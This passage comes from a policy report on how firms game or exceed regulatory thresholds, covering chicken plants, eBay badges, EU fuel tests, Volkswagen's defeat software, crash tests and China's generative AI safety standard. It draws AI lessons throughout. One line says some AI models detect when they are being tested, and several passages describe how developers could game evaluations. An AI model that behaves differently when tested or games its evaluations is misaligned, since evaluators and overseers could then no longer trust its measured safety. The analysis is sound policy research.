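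Plants whose average already put them in Category 1 also improved, by 3.8 points. The estimates for weaker plants were about as large but too imprecise to rule out chance. Plants with the best grade could therefore still have a reason to improve when the grade became public. Plants could not control Salmonella precisely, so one that aimed for exactly 6 positives would often have ended up with more. In the years when plants were publicly named, most finished well below the limit instead of bunching at it, much as Chen and Serfes's model predicts when a regulator's measurements are noisy.

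The 55 percent figure covers only the change when naming began. Ollinger and Bovay note in *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information* (2020) that the department had suggested as early as 2003 that it might name plants that failed its tests. Some plants had probably already improved to avoid being named.

#### The stricter grades of 2011

In July 2011, the department cut the number of positives allowed in Category 1 from 6 to 2 and in Category 2 from 12 to 5. Bovay estimated how results changed for plants with different records over the previous three years. The estimates exclude plants that later closed or left federal inspection.

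| Average positives per 51 tests, 2008–11 | Estimated change in the positive rate | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | Up 3.7 points | Could easily be chance |
| More than 2, up to 5 | Down 3.9 points | Borderline |
| More than 5 | Up 17.7 points | Unlikely to be chance |

Bovay concludes that middling plants worked to reach the new standard while the worst plants gave up on it. The worst plants did so badly that the estimated rate across all plants rose by 6.8 points, or about 140 percent.

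This overall estimate is hard to reconcile with the long-term record. The share of positive tests fell from 16.2 percent in 2005 to 2.4 percent in 2015, and plants that stayed in the industry averaged only 4.0 percent from 2011 to 2015. The estimate implies that the rate was about 5 percent in the months before the change and then more than doubled. A sudden rise in 2011 could have interrupted the long-term decline, but only briefly.

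The statistical evidence for the overall rise is also weak. When Bovay included every plant, the estimated increase was 5.8 points, and chance alone could produce a result that strong about one time in nine. The same calculation for July 2010, when no rule had changed, showed an apparent rise of 3 points. That may also be chance, or it may mean that part of the 2011 jump was seasonal. Other versions of the calculation gave increases of between 5.5 and 13.1 points, which makes it more believable that the rate rose than that it rose by any particular amount.

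The split between middling and poor plants is more useful than the total, although the evidence for it also comes from the months around a single date. The threshold for being named had moved only from 7 positives to 6, so the loss of the old Category 2 may have contributed more to the split. Plants in the worst group had been averaging about 8 positives per set. Before July 2011, a plant with 8 positives was in Category 2 and could fall to Category 3 if it reached 13. Afterwards, it was in the lowest category, and more positives could not lower its grade.

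### eBay's stricter badge

Until 2009, eBay gave a "Powerseller" badge to sellers with steady sales, at least 98 percent positive feedback and an average rating of at least 4.6 out of 5. That September, eBay replaced it with a "Top Rated Seller" badge, which also set strict limits on complaints and very low ratings. The new badge was worth more because it came with a 20 percent discount on eBay's sales fee and a higher position in search results. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10 percent to 4 percent, then partly recovered over the following year.

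*Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) used eBay's internal records to study the change. The rules were the same across the site, but some of its roughly 400 product categories lost fewer than 10 percent of their badged sellers and others lost as many as half. The researchers compared how quality changed in the more and less affected categories, measuring it as the share of all a seller's transactions that ended in positive feedback. Neither the public nor the badge rules used this figure, so sellers were less likely to be aiming at it.

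The table shows the change in this measure, in percentage points, for every additional 10 percent of a category's badged sellers who stood to lose the badge.

| Sellers | First 3 months | First 6 months | Months 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the badge | No clear change | No clear change | Up 1.1 |
| Lost it, then regained it within 3 months | Up 0.8 | Up 1.2 | Up 1.3 |
| Lost it and did not regain it within 3 months | No clear change | No clear change | Up 0.5 |
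| Had no badge before or after | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The early improvement came from sellers who lost the badge and soon regained it. This is partly true by definition, because a seller who fell short of the new rules could qualify only by doing better on what the rules measured. But these sellers also improved on the separate measure, which suggests that they improved their service and didn't just find a way to meet the criteria.

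Unlike the chicken plants that lost a grade, sellers who lost the badge did not visibly get worse, even though their prices fell by about 3 percent relative to those of sellers who had never had one. This is possibly because buyers could still see each seller's feedback score, so sellers still benefited from good service. Sellers who kept the badge didn't get worse either, although meeting the new standard was now enough to put them in the site's top class.

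#### New sellers at both ends

The stricter badge also changed who entered each category. In the model Hui and colleagues use, buyers think poorly of a seller without a badge when the badge is easy to get. Once the standard rises, many decent sellers lack one too, so buyers think better of unbadged sellers and pay them more. This attracts weak newcomers. Excellent newcomers also gain, because the badge now sets them apart more clearly. Middling newcomers, who would have earned the old badge but can't earn the new one, are less likely to enter.

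AEA's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), a summary of the published study, reports that the eBay data confirmed this pattern. The 2019 version supports it more clearly for the best new sellers than for the weakest. The top fifth of new sellers were noticeably better in the affected categories, while the weakest appeared to be worse, but that result could have been due to chance. The average quality of new sellers rose, and buyers gained about 2 percent, according to a rough calculation from auction bids.

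Hui told the AEA that a platform such as Uber might do better to lower its standards, because passengers need a reliable ride more than a superb driver. If a certificate for AI developers were strict but voluntary, lacking one could hurt a developer less, since many reasonably careful companies would also lack one. A mandatory pass mark would not have this effect, because developers that failed it could not sell at all.

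### Distance from the line

In all three cases, the firms that improved to meet a standard were mostly those within reach of it. The notch example shows why a stricter standard can also lower some firms' quality. With a benefit worth 8 for reaching a quality of 10, firms of types 7 and 9 both improve to 10.

Suppose the regulator now raises the line to 12. Type 9 would give up 4.5 to reach it, which is still worthwhile, so its quality rises again, by 2. Type 7 would have to give up 12.5, which is more than the benefit, so its quality falls by 3, back to 7. The worst chicken plants may have made a similar calculation in 2011. Even Chile's first threshold was too far away for most cookie makers, so they never faced the choice of whether to meet a stricter one.

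The Kenyan health facilities were also far below their standard, yet they improved across the range. The difference in penalties was probably important. A Kenyan clinic that stayed below the standard could be shut down, at least in principle, while a chicken plant in Category 3 was named on a website but could keep selling chicken. A firm far below a standard has more reason to close the gap if it could otherwise lose its business.

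Regulators can also set easier intermediate targets for firms that are far from meeting a threshold, as Chile did by tightening its thresholds in stages. *From High Bar to Uneven Bars* describes a field experiment in which a large online marketplace added a certificate that was easier to earn than its top one. Demand for good newer sellers rose, and they had a new reason to improve.

Regulators could also remove the threshold. Barahona and colleagues simulated a tax on each gram of sugar, which rewards a cookie maker for every gram it removes, even if the cookie is still very sweet. In the simulation, the best tax reduced sugar intake by 31 percent more than the best warning label, but shoppers benefited less from it because they had to pay the tax. Bovay recommends publishing each plant's actual test results or penalising the worst plants.

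For AI, the choice of penalty would matter most for developers well behind the leaders. If the only consequence of missing a safety threshold were a place on a public list, a developer far below it might accept the listing and stop spending on the test. A ban on release would force that developer to improve the model or withdraw it. Publishing each developer's score would give some credit for partial progress, if customers cared about the difference between a bad score and a slightly better one.

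## Products built to pass emissions and crash tests

A test remains valid when companies do only enough to pass it, but not when their products pass without having the quality it is meant to measure. A Chilean cereal maker that cuts sugar to 22.4 grams does no more than it has to, but the cereal does contain 22.4 grams. If a car uses 4 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres in the laboratory and 6 on the road, a good score doesn't mean the car is efficient.

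If products cluster at a valid threshold, regulators can tighten it and expect better products, at least from firms able to meet the new threshold. If firms can game the test, tightening the threshold may lead to more gaming, and the policy will still look successful in the official scores. This is roughly what happened with Europe's limits on carbon dioxide from cars.

### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

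Before September 2017, European carmakers had new models tested under the New European Driving Cycle. A professional driver drove the car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds, and the laboratory calculated fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions from the exhaust. For about a decade, the fuel figures mainly informed buyers. Then, in 2007, the EU announced a limit on the average emissions of each carmaker's new cars, which it enforced from 2012, and several countries began to base car taxes on the same figures. No carmaker met the limit when the EU announced it. If none had changed its cars, the average fine would have been €1,250 per car.

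Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared official fuel-use figures with the fuel that 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands bought. Most drove company cars and paid with a fuel card, entering the car's mileage at the pump. The researchers expressed the gap between on-road and official fuel use as a percentage of the official figure, so a car rated at 4 litres that uses 6 has a gap of 50 percent.

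The gap between official and on-road fuel consumption grew from about 12 percent for models released in 1998 to almost 55 percent for those released in 2014. From 2006 to 2014, the official figure for new models fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km to less than 4. On-road consumption fell only from 6.5 litres to 5.9 after 2008. Reynaert and Sallee conclude that about 65 percent of the official improvement since the policies began was false. The gap grew substantially at every carmaker they compared.

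All the carmakers faced the new policies at about the same time, leaving no unregulated group for comparison. The case for blaming the policies therefore rests largely on timing, since the gap had been fairly stable for years under the same test before the new policies. Changes in the mix of models, driving distances and seasons don't explain the growth, which remained between 34 and 46 percentage points across the main calculations. Company-car drivers may use more fuel than other people, but that would affect the size of the gap more than its growth.

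The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, found the same trend in a much wider set of data. Its report *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 sources covering 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The average gap rose from 8 percent in 2001 to 39 percent in 2017. The table shows the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars in the EU, with on-road figures estimated from drivers' reports to a German website.

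| | 2001 (g per km) | 2017 (g per km) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figure | 170 | 119 | Down 30% |
| On-road estimate | 182 | 163 | Down 10% |

On these figures, carmakers cut emissions by 51 grams in the laboratory but by only 19 grams on the road. The share of the laboratory cut that did not occur on the road is close to Reynaert and Sallee's 65 percent, although the period is longer and the drivers are different.

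#### How carmakers lowered the official figures

Much of the gaming was probably legal. The rules did not expressly stop carmakers from modifying the cars they submitted, and carmakers paid the laboratories that ran the tests. According to Reynaert and Sallee, carmakers removed side mirrors and optional equipment, taped over seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tires. They could also tune an engine to run efficiently at the exact speeds used in the test.

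Carmakers also supplied the figures for air and rolling resistance that laboratories used to set up the rollers. Independent testers measured higher resistance, and the difference accounts for more than a third of the gap, according to one estimate that Tietge and colleagues cite. Tolerances and other leeway in the laboratory procedure account for more than half, according to another. The estimates come from different studies and may overlap.

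Some of the gap between fuel use in the test and on the road came from real technology, such as systems that switch the engine off when the car stops, which save more fuel in the test than in ordinary driving. Laboratories also left the air conditioning off. But the gap tended to jump when a carmaker redesigned a model, which fits the idea that engineers were designing cars for the test.

The rule also put honest carmakers at a disadvantage, because rivals with less realistic figures could meet their targets more cheaply. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, a mandatory standard roughly tripled what one carmaker could gain by gaming the test while its competitors stayed honest. A careful firm may have to game a test to stay competitive.

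Car buyers may have benefited overall from gaming. False fuel figures lead some people to buy the wrong car, but gaming saves carmakers the cost of real compliance, and part of that saving reaches buyers as lower prices. In the simulations, this effect on prices was about ten times as large as the harm from bad choices. The calculation leaves out the extra carbon dioxide, which harms other people. Customers who benefit from gaming have little reason to police it. The same could be true of companies that buy a cheaper AI model from a developer that gamed a test for catastrophic risks.

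### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen went beyond exploiting leeway in the rules and committed fraud. Its diesel cars contained software that detected the US emissions test from steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The software turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Regulators confronted the company after researchers at West Virginia University found that the cars' emissions differed between the test and the road. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion over about 590,000 cars, according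 to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly whenever their software detected a test, so a laboratory that repeated the same procedure more carefully would have got the same clean result. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested, which raises a similar problem for evaluators.

### A new European test and fuel meters in cars

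After the scandal, the EU made on-road tests of nitrogen oxides mandatory for most new cars from September 2019. Traffic and weather vary on a road, so a carmaker can't tune a car to one fixed series of speeds. The on-road tests don't limit fuel use. For fuel use and carbon dioxide, the EU introduced a new laboratory procedure from September 2017 and required a fuel meter in every new car from 2021.

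The new procedure gave much more realistic figures. Based on drivers' reports in Germany, the gap for cars registered in 2018 was 30 percent under the old test and about 8 percent under the new one (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*). The gap under the new test grew to about 12 percent for 2023 cars, then apparently levelled off in 2024.

The fuel meters record a car's total fuel use and distance, so regulators no longer need drivers to report them. Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from 7.8 million cars and found a gap of 18 percent for 2021 cars and 19 percent for 2023 cars, excluding plug-in hybrids. These gaps are larger than the German ones for the same years, probably because the meters cover more company cars.

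On-road emissions from plug-in hybrids were 265 percent above the official figure in 2021 and 401 percent above it in 2023, mainly because the official calculation assumes people drive on electricity much more than they do. Carmakers can benefit from this assumption by selling more plug-in hybrids, without tampering with a test.

A more realistic test also doesn't make a car more efficient by itself. Excluding fully electric and other zero-emission cars, average official emissions fell by 16 percent between 2018 and 2023, while on-road emissions fell by only 1 percent. European national authorities must now also check the official values by testing cars already in use, according to the European Commission. The Commission must assess whether to adjust carmakers' results for their on-road performance from 2030. Unlike a more accurate label alone, such an adjustment would give carmakers a reason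 to close the gap between official and on-road emissions.

### Crash protection on one side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit funded by car insurers, crashes cars into barriers and publishes ratings from good to poor. No law requires a car to do well in these tests, but carmakers redesign their cars to earn better ratings.

In 2012, the institute introduced a test in which the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. This imitates a crash in which the corner of a car strikes a tree or pole. The test is hard to pass because the impact misses most of the structure that normally absorbs it. At first, about 10 percent of the vehicles tested earned a good rating and 40 percent a poor one. By mid-2016, carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these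 then earned a good rating.

The redesigned cars seem to have protected drivers in real crashes too. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of vehicles rated good were 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor, after adjusting for vehicle type, weight and driver characteristics. Other differences between the vehicles could still have contributed. But the figure covers all frontal crashes, so the benefit is probably larger in the kind of crash the test imitates.

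The institute then crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger's side. All seven had a good rating on the driver's side. *Small overlap gap*, its 2016 account, reports the results.

| Vehicle | Passenger-side result | Passenger-side structure compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly weaker |
| Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical |
| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly weaker |
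| Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Much weaker |
| Subaru Forester | Marginal | Much weaker |
| Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Crushed inward up to 10 inches further |
| Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Crushed inward up to 13 inches further |

The RAV4's door opened, and the pillar that holds the Rogue's door hinges tore off. Engineers could see that these two vehicles had different structures on each side. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical, and the difference between their two sides showed only in a crash. The other three vehicles held up about equally well on both sides, although the Encore lost marks because the driver dummy's head slid between the airbags.

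IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) also explains why the carmakers' choice was not unreasonable. Cars always have a driver but often have no front passenger. The institute had itself encouraged carmakers to strengthen the driver's side first if this let them improve more vehicles quickly. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals can also make the driver's side a little stronger.

A second check suggests that testing on only one side was still a large part of the reason. The RAV4 and the CR-V both did well when the institute put them through an older crash test on the passenger's side, in which 40 percent of the front hits the barrier. Countries that drive on the left run this older test on the opposite side, so a model sold around the world has to pass on both. No other organisation ran the newer test, so carmakers didn't have the same reason to strengthen both sides for it.

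#### How quickly carmakers responded

The institute warned in June 2016 that it might start rating the passenger's side. It published the first ratings 16 months later. Ten of 13 midsize cars were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). No car's structure was rated poor or marginal. Cars needed at least an acceptable passenger-side rating to win the institute's top award for 2018.

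Midsize cars may have been better than small SUVs all along, so this comparison could exaggerate the speed of the response. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of a later group of seven small SUVs earned a good rating, compared with one of the original seven. But the Forester kept its marginal rating through the 2018 model year, and FenderBender (2018) reported problems including structural collapse and an airbag failure in that year's tests of midsize SUVs. By March 2023, virtually every vehicle the institute tested earned a good rating on both sides.

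### Features that made narrow passing easy

Carmakers knew the European fuel test and the driver-side crash test in advance, and neither test varied from car to car. This predictability undermined the fuel test much more than the crash test. A carmaker can improve a fuel result with tape and hard tires, but it can prepare for a 40-mile-per-hour impact only by building a car that withstands it, at least on the side that hits the barrier. A published AI evaluation would be harder to game if the cheapest way to pass it were to build the safeguard it was meant to measure.

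Carmakers' control over the fuel test made gaming even easier. In CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), Uwe Tietge of the ICCT points out that independent testing of cars on the road has long been standard in the United States, where the gap has grown much less than in Europe. American rules are also more explicit about the condition of the test car, so independent testing may not fully explain the difference. The new European procedure also changed several things at once, so the drop from 30 to 8 percent doesn't show which change mattered most.

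Refrigerator makers in Europe certify their own products' efficiency for the EU energy label. *Cold case* (Goeschl, 2019) examines this system using forensic economics, which looks in market data for signs of conduct that firms would prefer to hide. Because manufacturers certify themselves, when appliances cluster at the threshold for a better class, as European washing machines did, some manufacturers may have overstated efficiency instead of improving the machine. Authorities can check by buying appliances and testing them independently. Makers do sometimes understate energy use, as with the American refrigerators that lost their Energy Star label in 2010.

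Independent testers can't solve the problem if they measure too little. Carmakers had no control over the driver-side crash test, yet several still left the passenger's side weak. The institute accepts carmakers' own results for passenger-side ratings, but requires them to follow its procedure and submit video and data. It also repeats some of the tests. Changing what the test covered seems to have mattered more than keeping carmakers out of the testing.

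The institute later found a similar weakness in the back seat. All vehicles had earned good ratings in its older crash test, but most of those it tested with extra measurements did not adequately protect a rear passenger's head and neck, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers*. In 2025, an acceptable rating in the updated test was enough for the institute's lower award. For 2026, both awards require a good rating. When IIHS announced the winners, 63 vehicles had qualified, up from 48 at the same point a year earlier.

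## Quality above the legal minimum

A firm can lower its quality to the legal minimum only if it starts above that minimum, and many of the carmakers, cereal makers and clinics in the earlier studies started below it. Studies of American child care centres, paper mills and washing machines cover a wider range of quality, including firms and products well above what the law required.

### Child care centres

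American states set minimum standards for child care centres, such as how many infants one staff member may look after. *An Empirical Investigation of Firms' Responses to Minimum Standards Regulations* (Chipty and Witte, 1997) studied how centres responded in a nationally representative sample of markets. It found that standards made centres more likely to leave some markets. When very high standards drove out good centres, the average and highest quality in the market fell.

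Where no childcare centres left the market, standards could raise both the average and the highest quality. Chipty and Witte suggest that better centres raised their quality to stay ahead of weaker rivals that the law had forced to improve, as Ronnen predicted.

The highest quality can therefore fall without strong firms lowering their quality to the legal minimum. If three centres score 50, 70 and 90 and the best one closes, the highest score falls to 70, even though neither of the other two has got worse.

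In the notch example, a firm above the pass mark has no reason to leave the market. A good child care centre might have one, because states regulate staffing and qualifications rather than the quality of care. A centre with excellent teachers who lack the required diplomas would have to replace them or close. An AI law could cause a similar problem if it required a particular safeguard and a careful developer relied on a different one.

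Hotz and Xiao (2005), in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care*, studied the same industry using censuses from 1987, 1992 and 1997, which let them see what happened when a state changed its rules. Chipty and Witte had compared centres at a single point in time. Such a comparison can make rules look effective even if they achieve nothing, because states where parents care most about quality may have both stricter rules and better centres. Hotz and Xiao's estimates often changed sign once they allowed for lasting differences between states, which is a reason to treat the earlier results with caution.

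The measure of high quality was the share of child care centres with a voluntary national accreditation, which requires much more than any state's minimum. Only 9.4 percent of centres had it in 1997. When a state allowed each staff member one fewer infant, the number of centres in an average area fell by 9 to 11 percent, but the share with accreditation rose. Requiring an extra year of education for directors reduced the number of centres by 3 to 4 percent and lowered the share with accreditation.

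The accredited share can rise without any centre improving. If 9 of 100 centres are accredited and 10 of the others close, the share rises from 9 to 10 percent. But an earlier version of the research, *The Impact of Minimum Quality Standards on Firm Entry, Exit and Product Quality*, reports that stricter staffing rules also made existing centres more likely to gain accreditation. These centres faced less competition and earned higher profits, whereas in Ronnen's model a standard increases competition. Some centres may therefore have improved for a different reason, perhaps because they had more money to spend.

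Hotz and Xiao's results match Chipty and Witte's most closely when rich and poor areas are separated. In the richest areas, stricter staffing rules did not reduce the number of centres, and accreditation rose. In the poorest, centres disappeared and accreditation seems to have fallen. Chipty and Witte likewise found that quality rose where centres stayed and fell where they left. However, Hotz and Xiao's estimates of the differences in accreditation between rich and poor areas are imprecise, and only four states changed an existing limit on infants per staff member during the decade.

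Parents also moved from centres to home-based care, which states usually regulate more lightly. When staffing rules for centres became stricter, people who looked after children in their own homes earned more, probably in part because they took in more children. Customers of a regulated AI developer could likewise switch to a model that the law doesn't cover.

### Paper mills

Shimshack and Ward (2007), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, followed 251 large American pulp and paper mills over 168 months between 1990 and 2004. Each mill's permit limited its discharges of suspended solids and of organic matter that uses up oxygen in the water. The average mill discharged 31 percent of the solids and 38 percent of the organic matter that its permit allowed. In a typical month, about 1 percent of mills exceeded a limit.

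State regulators seldom punished mills that broke a limit. They issued 39 fines for these pollutants, with a median of $9,000, although mills broke a limit about 600 times, counting at most one violation per mill per month. But a fine on one mill led other mills in the same state to cut their discharges of organic matter by about 6 percent and of solids by about 8 percent over the following year.

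Shimshack and Ward found that the whole range of discharges shifted, including the cleaner end, so mills near their limits were not the only ones that responded. The table shows discharges as a percentage of the permitted level, with changes in percentage points.

| Position in the range | Organic matter: usual level | Organic matter: change after a fine on another mill | Solids: usual level | Solids: change after a fine on another mill |
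|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of readings are lower | 17% | Down 2.6 | 13% | Down 2.2 |
| Half are lower | 33% | Down 2.3 | 25% | Down 3.5 |
| Three-quarters are lower | 55% | Down 3.9 | 43% | Down 5.3 |
| Nine-tenths are lower | 75% | Down 4.1 | 62% | Down 5.7 |

Mills reported their own discharges, so they could have responded to a fine by underreporting their pollution instead of reducing it. But employees who falsify reports risk prison, and Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported different figures when inspectors were taking samples. The effect also disappeared when they randomly assigned the fines to mills in their analysis.

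#### Why clean mills became cleaner

A mill can't control its discharges exactly, because it treats wastewater with microorganisms that are sensitive to temperature and acidity, often in outdoor basins exposed to the weather. About half of the violations for organic matter came from mills that usually discharged less than half the amount allowed. When a fine seems more likely, even a mill with a good record has reason to widen its safety margin. As this explanation predicts, mills with a higher risk of accidentally exceeding the limit for organic matter reduced their discharges of it more after another mill was fined.

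The risk of exceeding the limit for solids made no clear difference to how much mills cut solids. Mills cut solids more when they risked violating the limit for organic matter. The same treatment removes both pollutants, so the drop in solids was probably in part a side effect of removing organic matter.

These explanations account only for changes in the margin. Shimshack and Ward do not try to explain why mills usually discharged so much less than they were allowed. Other researchers have pointed to pressure from customers and local communities. Mills may also have built large treatment plants in case the limits got stricter, then found that running them at full strength cost little. However, an earlier study of the industry rejected the idea that further cuts were almost free.

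### Safety margins in AI evaluations

Like the mills, a developer facing a noisy evaluation would need a safety margin, and more noise would require a larger margin. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and random error has a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds of results are within 5 points of the model's true score.

| Model's true score | Chance of failing one test |
|---|---|
| 55 | 84% |
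| 60 | 50% |
| 65 | 16% |
| 70 | 2% |

A developer that wanted no more than a 2 percent chance of failure would aim for 70. If a better test reduced the standard deviation to 2 points, the developer could aim for 64. A more precise test is usually an improvement, but it would also give developers less reason to exceed the pass mark.

If a developer could take the test repeatedly and submit its best result, noise would reverse the incentive and let it aim below the pass mark. A model with a true score of 55 has a 16 percent chance of passing on a single try, but an 82 percent chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

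The mills also had to report discharges every month, so they needed a margin all year. A developer would need a lasting margin only if the regulator could test the model again after release.

The side effect on solids might have an equivalent in AI. A filter that blocks dangerous requests could reduce help with both biological weapons and cyberattacks. If a developer strengthened the filter to pass the harder of two tests, it might easily exceed the pass mark on the other. This would not happen if each test needed a separate safeguard.

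### Washing machines under a rising standard

In 2001, the US Department of Energy adopted a stricter minimum efficiency for washing machines, to take effect in two steps. The requirement for the voluntary Energy Star label rose on the same dates. The scores below measure washing capacity per unit of energy, so higher is better.

| In effect from | Legal minimum for standard-size machines | Energy Star requirement |
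|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | 1.04 | 1.42 |
| January 2007 | 1.26 | 1.72 |

Energy Star had required 1.26 before 2004, so the second step turned the old requirement for a voluntary label into the legal minimum.

In *Appliance Efficiency Standards and Price Discrimination*, Spurlock (2013) found that after efficiency standards changed, manufacturers introduced more new models in the most efficient part of the market rather than moving toward the legal minimum. The average machine in the sales data used 447 kilowatt-hours a year in 2004 and 312 in 2007. Average prices did not rise significantly, and prices of existing models fell by about $37 when the first change took effect and $13 when the second did.

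Spurlock argues that manufacturers had been making cheap machines less efficient than they could have been, to keep customers who cared about efficiency from buying them. Suppose thrifty buyers value each unit of efficiency at $10 and keen buyers value it at $20. A basic machine with 10 units sells for $100. It is worth $200 to a keen buyer, who would gain $100 by choosing it. The best machine, with 30 units, is worth $600 to that buyer, so the manufacturer can charge at most $500 for it.

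If the law now requires at least 15 units, the basic machine sells for $150 and a keen buyer would gain $150 from it. The manufacturer therefore has to cut the price of the best machine to $450, even though that machine has not changed. In Spurlock's data, the largest immediate price drops were for machines of middle and lower efficiency, whose prices would not have fallen in a perfectly competitive market.

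This example explains the lower prices but not the new efficient models, for which Spurlock relies on Ronnen's prediction.

Brucal and Roberts (2019), in *Do energy efficiency standards hurt consumers?*, studied American appliance sales from 2001 to 2011. They tracked how the prices of individual models changed over time, then treated the rest of the change in average prices as a change in quality. Their measure of quality therefore includes anything buyers pay more for. In an earlier summary, they report that washing machines became more convenient and saved more space as well as energy.

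According to the 2017 version of Brucal and Roberts's study, washing machine quality rose by an average of 2.0 percent a month in the year around the 2007 change, compared with 0.7 percent before and 0.9 percent afterwards. The difference was smaller around 2004. The extra improvement relative to refrigerators and air conditioners was small enough to be due to chance. This comparison may understate the effect, because manufacturers often introduced new refrigerators at the same time as new washing machines. There is stronger evidence that prices fell for machines of the same quality.

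The average age of the models on sale also dropped sharply around the 2004 change, as new models replaced old ones. Brucal and Roberts attribute much of the fall in prices to manufacturers' new models competing with their own older ones, rather than to competition between manufacturers. This explanation fits less well with Ronnen's theoretical model, which is about rival firms.

The effects of the legal minimum are also hard to separate from those of the label. The 2017 estimates suggest that quality improved about as much when only the Energy Star requirement changed, although those estimates could also be due to chance. A stricter minimum did not visibly lower the efficiency of the best machines, but manufacturers also had a stricter label to aim for. The European Union's top label class likewise led manufacturers to exceed the legal minimum. An AI law that set only a pass mark would not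 provide this incentive.

### When firms stayed above the minimum

The paper mills widened their safety margins when they could not predict their discharges exactly and had reason to expect a fine. A firm doesn't need a margin if there is no penalty for a violation, or if it can control its result exactly, however severe the penalty.

The fines on mills were small, but they showed that a state was willing to act. There are so few frontier developers that a fine on one would probably get the attention of the rest. However, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company it applies to. Developers might take a regulator more seriously if it had delayed a release.

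Firms also stayed above the minimum where customers could recognise better quality and pay for it. Washing machine buyers had an efficiency label, parents could use accreditation to identify good child care, and patients in the Kenyan trial could see some of what inspectors checked. Users of AI models usually have less information about quality.

Firms have another reason to exceed a standard when they expect it to rise, as refrigerator makers did. Washing machine makers knew in 2001 what the law would require in 2007, so, like Chilean food companies, they had less reason to hold back improvements. Regulators would struggle to set standards for AI evaluations that far ahead, because a test that is demanding today may be too easy for models in a few years.

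## AI tests already required in China and New York City

China sets pass marks for tests of chatbots and other generative AI services. This is the closest existing case to a mandated pass mark for frontier models. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of their hiring software, but an employer can comply regardless of the results.

### China's three question banks

A company must register a generative AI service with the Chinese authorities before offering it to the Chinese public if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Bit Wise explains in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that the company must submit its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data.

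*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025, contains the tests. It lists 31 risks and describes three banks of questions for developers to build.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Questions drawn for the test | Pass mark |
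|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 1,000 for people to judge and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Developers have to update the general questions and the must-refuse questions at least once a month.

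The third bank covers subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health. A model that refused everything would pass the refusal test but fail this one, so developers need a model that can tell a permitted question about Chinese history from a forbidden one. Like dishwasher makers, who had to meet requirements for both water and energy, they have to balance two measures when improving one can worsen the other.

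The 90 percent mark applies to the model's own output, before any other software changes it. On paper, then, a developer can't reach it just by adding a filter that catches bad answers.

With a sample of 300 questions, the result depends partly on chance. If the questions are drawn at random, a model that refuses exactly 95 percent of such questions will fail the test about 43 percent of the time, while one that refuses 97 percent will fail about 2 percent of the time. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advises developers to aim for at least 97 percent and to write 5,000 to 10,000 general questions instead of 2,000.

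Bit Wise reports that NetEase gives this advice because, it says, provincial regulators often demand higher scores than the written rules require. A developer at 97 percent may therefore be meeting an unwritten pass mark rather than exceeding the written one. However, NetEase has something to gain from making the process sound hard, and the advice also looks like the safety margin a noisy test should produce.

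### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models first. An earlier version of the rules, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), lets them hire an outside agency instead, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that essentially nobody does. When a company assesses its own model, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal matters must sign the report.

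Regulators then run their own tests before they approve the service, and these may not resemble the ones in the standard. A developer that wrote itself easy questions could pass its own test but would then face unfamiliar questions from the regulators. The government's tests are probably harder to game, and nobody outside the government knows their pass mark.

The standard suggests that developers build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, then test the model again. This is sensible engineering, but if the same questions appear in the formal assessment, the score partly measures how well the model has learned those questions. Monthly updates to the bank would help more if someone other than the developer wrote them.

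### From technical document to national standard

TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published its technical document in February 2024. It had the same question bank sizes and pass marks as now, all in the main text. In May 2024, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China (2024) moved them to an appendix marked "for reference" in a draft national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*. The final standard returned the 90 percent mark to the main text but left the two refusal rates in the appendix.

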